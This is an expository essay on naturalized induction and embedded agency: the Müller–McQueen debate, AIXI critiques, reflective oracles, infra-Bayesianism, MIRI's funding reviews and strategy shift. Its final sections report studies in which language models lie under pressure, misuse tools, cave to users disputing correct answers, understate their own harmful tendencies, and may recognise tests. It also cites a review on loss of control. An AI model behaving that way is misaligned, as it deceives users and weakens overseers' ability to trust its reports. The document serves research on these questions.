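In July 2026 Müller and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen published *Realism about the external world*, an adversarial collaboration in which McQueen defends the view that we all live in one physical world. McQueen first objects that nobody has said what the probabilities are probabilities of. If a self is something that moves from one state to the next, then there is a definite number of selves, which Müller denies, and a relative's self may have moved to an unlikely state and left you talking to an empty shell. If a self is only a bundle of connected states, something has to connect them. Continuity in space and time can do this in the physical world, but abstract patterns have no such continuity. Your present state has successors in which you read the next sentence, read this one again or throw the page away, and all of them exist equally. If the self were tied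 to its most probable successors, nothing improbable could happen to anyone.

Müller answers that physicists use the probabilities of quantum theory successfully without agreeing on what they mean. If a machine duplicates Alice ten times in succession, there are 1,024 people at the end, all equally conscious, and his theory gives the chance she should assign in advance to becoming each of them, without assuming any further thing called a self. The comparison with quantum theory is weaker than it looks, because physicists can repeat an experiment and publish the frequencies, whereas only Alice could check her forecast, and only once. Müller concedes that, for this reason, the interpretation needs more work.

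The other objection concerns Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance from random matter, with false memories. Some cosmological models predict far more of them than ordinary brains, which seems to imply that you are probably one and about to disintegrate. Müller replies that the number of copies is irrelevant, and that induction from your present state favors your experience continuing as normal. McQueen points out that a self state includes more than its owner is aware of. Müller's own example is an insect whose nervous system registers the edge of a table without the insect noticing. The outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might register the chaos around it in the same way, which would make its disintegration predictable.

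Müller answers that matter thrown together at random has almost no correlation between its parts, so nearly all Boltzmann brains contain no trace of their surroundings. This deals with the typical case, but it doesn't help an agent who can inspect only part of their own state and wonders what the rest contains. McQueen and Müller agree that how such an agent should make predictions is an open question, and any learning method based on the theory would need an answer to it.

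## Whether researchers accept any proposal, and whether they think one is needed

No formal theory of embedded reasoning has general acceptance, and most researchers who propose one claim to have solved only part of the problem. McQueen and Müller, for example, leave a basic question open. Jessica Taylor still called naturalized induction an open problem after helping to develop reflective oracles, and Garrabrant and colleagues claimed only a partial solution to logical uncertainty. Wyeth writes that self-reflective AIXI "solves some problems of ideal embedded agency" and calls the work preliminary. Kosoy and Appel made the strongest claim, that infra-Bayesian physicalism is a formal theory of naturalized induction, but Kosoy later described it as a best guess.

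### Who has taken up the proposals

Researchers agree more about what is wrong with AIXI than about how to fix it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote, has an appendix section titled "Failure of AIXI to model embedded agency". Its argument is narrower than MIRI's because it concerns only environments that contain a second AIXI, whereas the anvil problem is about the agent's own hardware.

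Lewandowski and colleagues came to embedded agents from continual learning and developed different foundations. They define complexity using the agent's environment as the universal machine. This avoids the arbitrary choice of machine in Solomonoff induction, but only someone who already knows the environment could apply the definition.

Reflective oracles are the formal tool that researchers have most visibly returned to. Ten years after their invention, both Wyeth and the Google team based agents on them. Wyeth writes that adding a reflective oracle "completely solves" the problem of an agent being too powerful to appear in its own hypotheses, but also that the theory must eventually move beyond such an idealized setting.

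Infra-Bayesianism has had a mixed reception. One of its papers on regret bounds appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory, but Kosoy and Appel published the physicalist theory as forum posts. Kosoy has made most of the later changes to the theory and based PreDCA, a proposal for AI alignment, on it. In a public review on the forum about a year after the posts, one reader who wanted to understand naturalized induction declined to judge the theory because they found the mathematics too confusing. Another wanted an explanation with almost no mathematics.

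A third reader asked for an explanation of the monotonicity principle without symbols. Kosoy gave one, and the reader immediately objected that people can imagine outcomes worse than death, which Kosoy considers the strongest objection to the theory. Apparently the notation had kept readers from seeing a problem they were able to recognize. Few people have been in a position to check the theory, so its lack of acceptance is only weak evidence against it.

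### The outside reviews of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, commissioned reviews of MIRI's research before deciding how much to give it. MIRI submitted five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Four technical advisers and eight academics took part, and a foundation employee spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

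None of the five items was about naturalized induction. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with systems that reason about their own reasoning. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid papers co-written by one of its advisers, Paul Christiano, which included the 2015 game-theory paper on reflective oracles. The reviews are therefore an early assessment of the research program around the problem, not of any solution to it.

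The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The foundation gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $3 million over two years it had considered. MIRI had predicted reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had time for much longer discussions.

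Logical induction was the fifth item, and no outside academic reviewed it because MIRI had not yet published it. A year later, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favorably. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical of the research on balance because of what its advisers had said.

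In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied to the reviewers. One adviser had objected that long-run guarantees reveal little about safety. A system with limited computing power can meet such a guarantee even if it assigns certainty to a claim it hasn't proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct the mistake. Soares answered that the research was using simple models to fill the most basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning.

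The adviser's objection also applies to most later theorems about embedded agents, including the convergence results for reflective oracles and for the Google team's agents. The infra-Bayesian regret bounds are an exception because they limit an agent's losses over any given number of rounds.

### MIRI's change of course

MIRI has changed its priorities several times since it put naturalized induction on its agenda. MIRI (2024) writes in a strategy update that it began focusing on its Agent Foundations program in 2013 and turned to more engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020. Soares wrote at the end of 2020 that this research had "largely failed". Agent Foundations continued on a smaller scale, and MIRI presented Kosoy's paper on forecasting with incomplete models as work on "issues in naturalized induction". In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities.

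The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to work independently. MIRI (2024) praised the team's "stellar work" in its newsletter but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. Demski (abramdemski, 2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

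Some readers found the decision hard to reconcile with MIRI's new goal of halting AI development. One asked why MIRI wouldn't support research on problems that someone would have to solve during the halt. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership didn't have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep funding it, though the employee thought it was good that the team existed. MIRI's *Research* page now describes alignment research as a fairly small part of MIRI's activities. The page lists the logical induction paper among past work, but not Soares's report on realistic world-models.

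In these statements, MIRI gives lack of time as its reason and does not call the problem solved, badly posed or unimportant. In a poll in the fall of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years. MIRI had thus come to expect a short timeline, the case in which Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought the research would be of little use.

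### Trusting a system without a theory of its situation

Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism about time can still think that nobody can rely on a very capable AI until the problem is solved. An adviser to Open Philanthropy had doubted that a solution was needed, expecting real systems to be heuristic reasoners that use logic only when it is useful. Soares answered that heuristics approximate something, and "if the heuristics are approximating something that wouldn't work," the approximation probably won't work well either. Designers therefore need to know how reliable reasoning about oneself differs from reasoning that fails.

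The argument is especially strong for naturalized induction because the most important cases are hard to test. Engineers can watch a robot open a thousand doors, but not choose a thousand times whether to destroy its only computer. Its good record with doors doesn't show what it expects to happen after the computer is destroyed. Engineers could use a theory to work out which beliefs the robot's method of learning leads to in such a case. Without one, they have to assume that its behavior in tests will carry over to a situation that differs from all of them.

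People more or less trust their own reasoning without a formal theory of it, and an adviser thought that probabilistic AI systems could do the same with similar evidence. Soares largely agreed, and said that one aim of the research was to formalize this intuition. But evolution and long experience have given us some idea of when human judgment is reliable, and we have much less experience with machines.

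Soares traced the dispute to two questions. The first was how hard it would be to make a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning. The second was whether basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first. Later events support the advisers on the second question, since deep learning produced today's most capable systems and the theory of embedded agents had little visible effect on their design. Those events haven't settled the first question. Engineers have evidently built capable systems without solving naturalized induction, but this doesn't show that they know when to trust those systems.

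### Separating embeddedness from limited computing power

Wyeth accepts much of MIRI's criticism of AIXI but thinks it combines two problems of very different difficulty. Some of AIXI's faults have little to do with computing power. Radiation can corrupt a robot's actions however fast it computes, and an agent with unlimited computing power still needs to decide what its choice implies about a copy of itself. Reflective oracles make such questions approachable. Wyeth compares programs that use an oracle to "flexible lego blocks" because a researcher can insert an agent's program into a program for its world and evaluate how well the agent does. Soares wanted something close to this in 2015.

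The other problem is how an agent should reason with the computing power it has. A complete answer would be something like the best program for each physical machine, and Wyeth notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the whole problem of AI in similar terms. Even an approximate answer would seem to solve AI in practice. On this view, a theory of reasoning with limited computing power would have to solve nearly everything else in AI too, so the lack of one isn't a special failure of research on naturalized induction.

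Wyeth sees two main approaches to the bounded problem. One assigns probabilities to the results of unfinished computations, as logical induction does. The best proposals of this kind outperform every method that runs in polynomial time, but they take exponential time. In the other approach, infra-Bayesianism, some results have no probabilities, and researchers look for algorithms with provable guarantees. Wyeth finds it "more promising the more I look into it", but suspects that it will describe a superintelligence only if someone builds the superintelligence from the theory's algorithms, because a different superintelligence could have improved on them.

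Wyeth also identifies a weakness in separating the two problems. In a world with limited computing power, every agent inside it is limited too, so a theory of unlimited embedded agents might be a "theory of nothing". One could try to define the ideal as a limit in which the agent and its world both grow, but the result may depend on how fast each one grows. If an agent performs 1,000 steps while its world performs 2,000, and both numbers increase in proportion, the agent always has half of its world's power. If the world instead performs the square of the agent's number of steps, the agent falls further behind as both grow. A reflective oracle makes the agent as powerful as its world, which matches neither case.

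Wyeth's division is still useful because it shows that more computing power alone wouldn't fix AIXI. But it is too early to call the version with unlimited computing power solved, because Wyeth's theorem about self-trust is broken and the examples of the swimmer and the radiation robot still place conflicting demands on the theory.

### What language models know about themselves

A formal solution may be unnecessary because training already solves the problem in practice. Without being given bridge rules, language models have learned from ordinary text what language models are, that they run on computers in data centers, and that a computer without power stops. They also predict their own outputs the same way they predict the rest of a sequence, as the Google team's ideal agent does. Hutter expected AIXI to form a model of itself by observation, and trained models may already be doing something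 similar. If so, a theory would only explain an ability that they acquire without it.

Several experiments reviewed in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) support this. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behavior better than another model did, even when the other model had trained on records of that behavior. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure code, and it could then state that its code was insecure, although nobody had trained it to describe itself.

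Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether models react differently to their own writing. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then processed all five sets of answers. At every step, the researchers measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about what comes next. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits) in models with about 70 billion. It was essentially absent in models that had not been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

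This is partly because the models track how surprising the latest word was, given their own earlier predictions, and become more confident when it wasn't surprising. A predictor can use this method to distinguish its own outputs from other inputs without any belief about what it is or where it runs. The models could also report when someone else had written the start of their answer, but Asvin G. and Lindsey found that they used a different mechanism for this.

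Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether models can predict their own behavior. They used nine evaluations of behaviors such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. They tested six smaller models and three frontier models, running each frontier model with and without reasoning. To test giving in, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in each of many school and university subjects, then asked it to predict those rates. They scored predictions by correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match in pattern and 0 for none.

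| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
| --- | --- |
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
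| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. Frontier models were no better than smaller models at identifying their own tendencies. Models predicted lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for a generic agent, by 15 percentage points on average.

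The models differed enough for self-knowledge to be possible. On tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model. However, the experimenters showed each model only the start of a long interaction in those tests, so its poor predictions may partly reflect how hard such interactions are to predict.

The two experiments don't contradict each other, since a model can recognize its own writing without knowing how it will behave. But a review of the wider evidence, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), calls the findings on situational awareness conflicted and judges the property "weakly implausible" in current models. Its main concern is that a model may recognize a test because it memorized the test, or describe itself with phrases it learned in training.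 The review counts work by Binder and colleagues as negative evidence, because models' ability to classify their own internal states didn't generalize reliably.

Blandfort and Pawar's models had some idea of how AI assistants behave but little idea of which assistant they were. Reflective AIXI has a similar fault, because it can describe agents of its own kind but can't pick itself out among them. Blandfort and Pawar's result counts against the claim that training already provides good self-models, but it doesn't prove that a formal theory is necessary, because better training might fix the models' fault.

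Better results wouldn't settle the matter either. They would show that a learned predictor can represent itself without explicit bridge rules, which Bensinger's critics always thought possible. Naturalized induction is also about when such learning is reliable, including in situations unlike any in the training data. In a more relevant experiment, researchers would tell a model about a specific change to its weights or hardware and ask it to predict how the change would affect its answers.

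Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning experiment shows one difficulty with such a test. They trained models on records of the models' own behavior, and the models got better at predicting the behavior in the records. But the training also changed that behavior, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before it. Training on new records could change the behavior again. A reflective oracle avoids this problem by definition, but nothing guarantees that repeated fine-tuning will ever make a model's predictions match its behavior.
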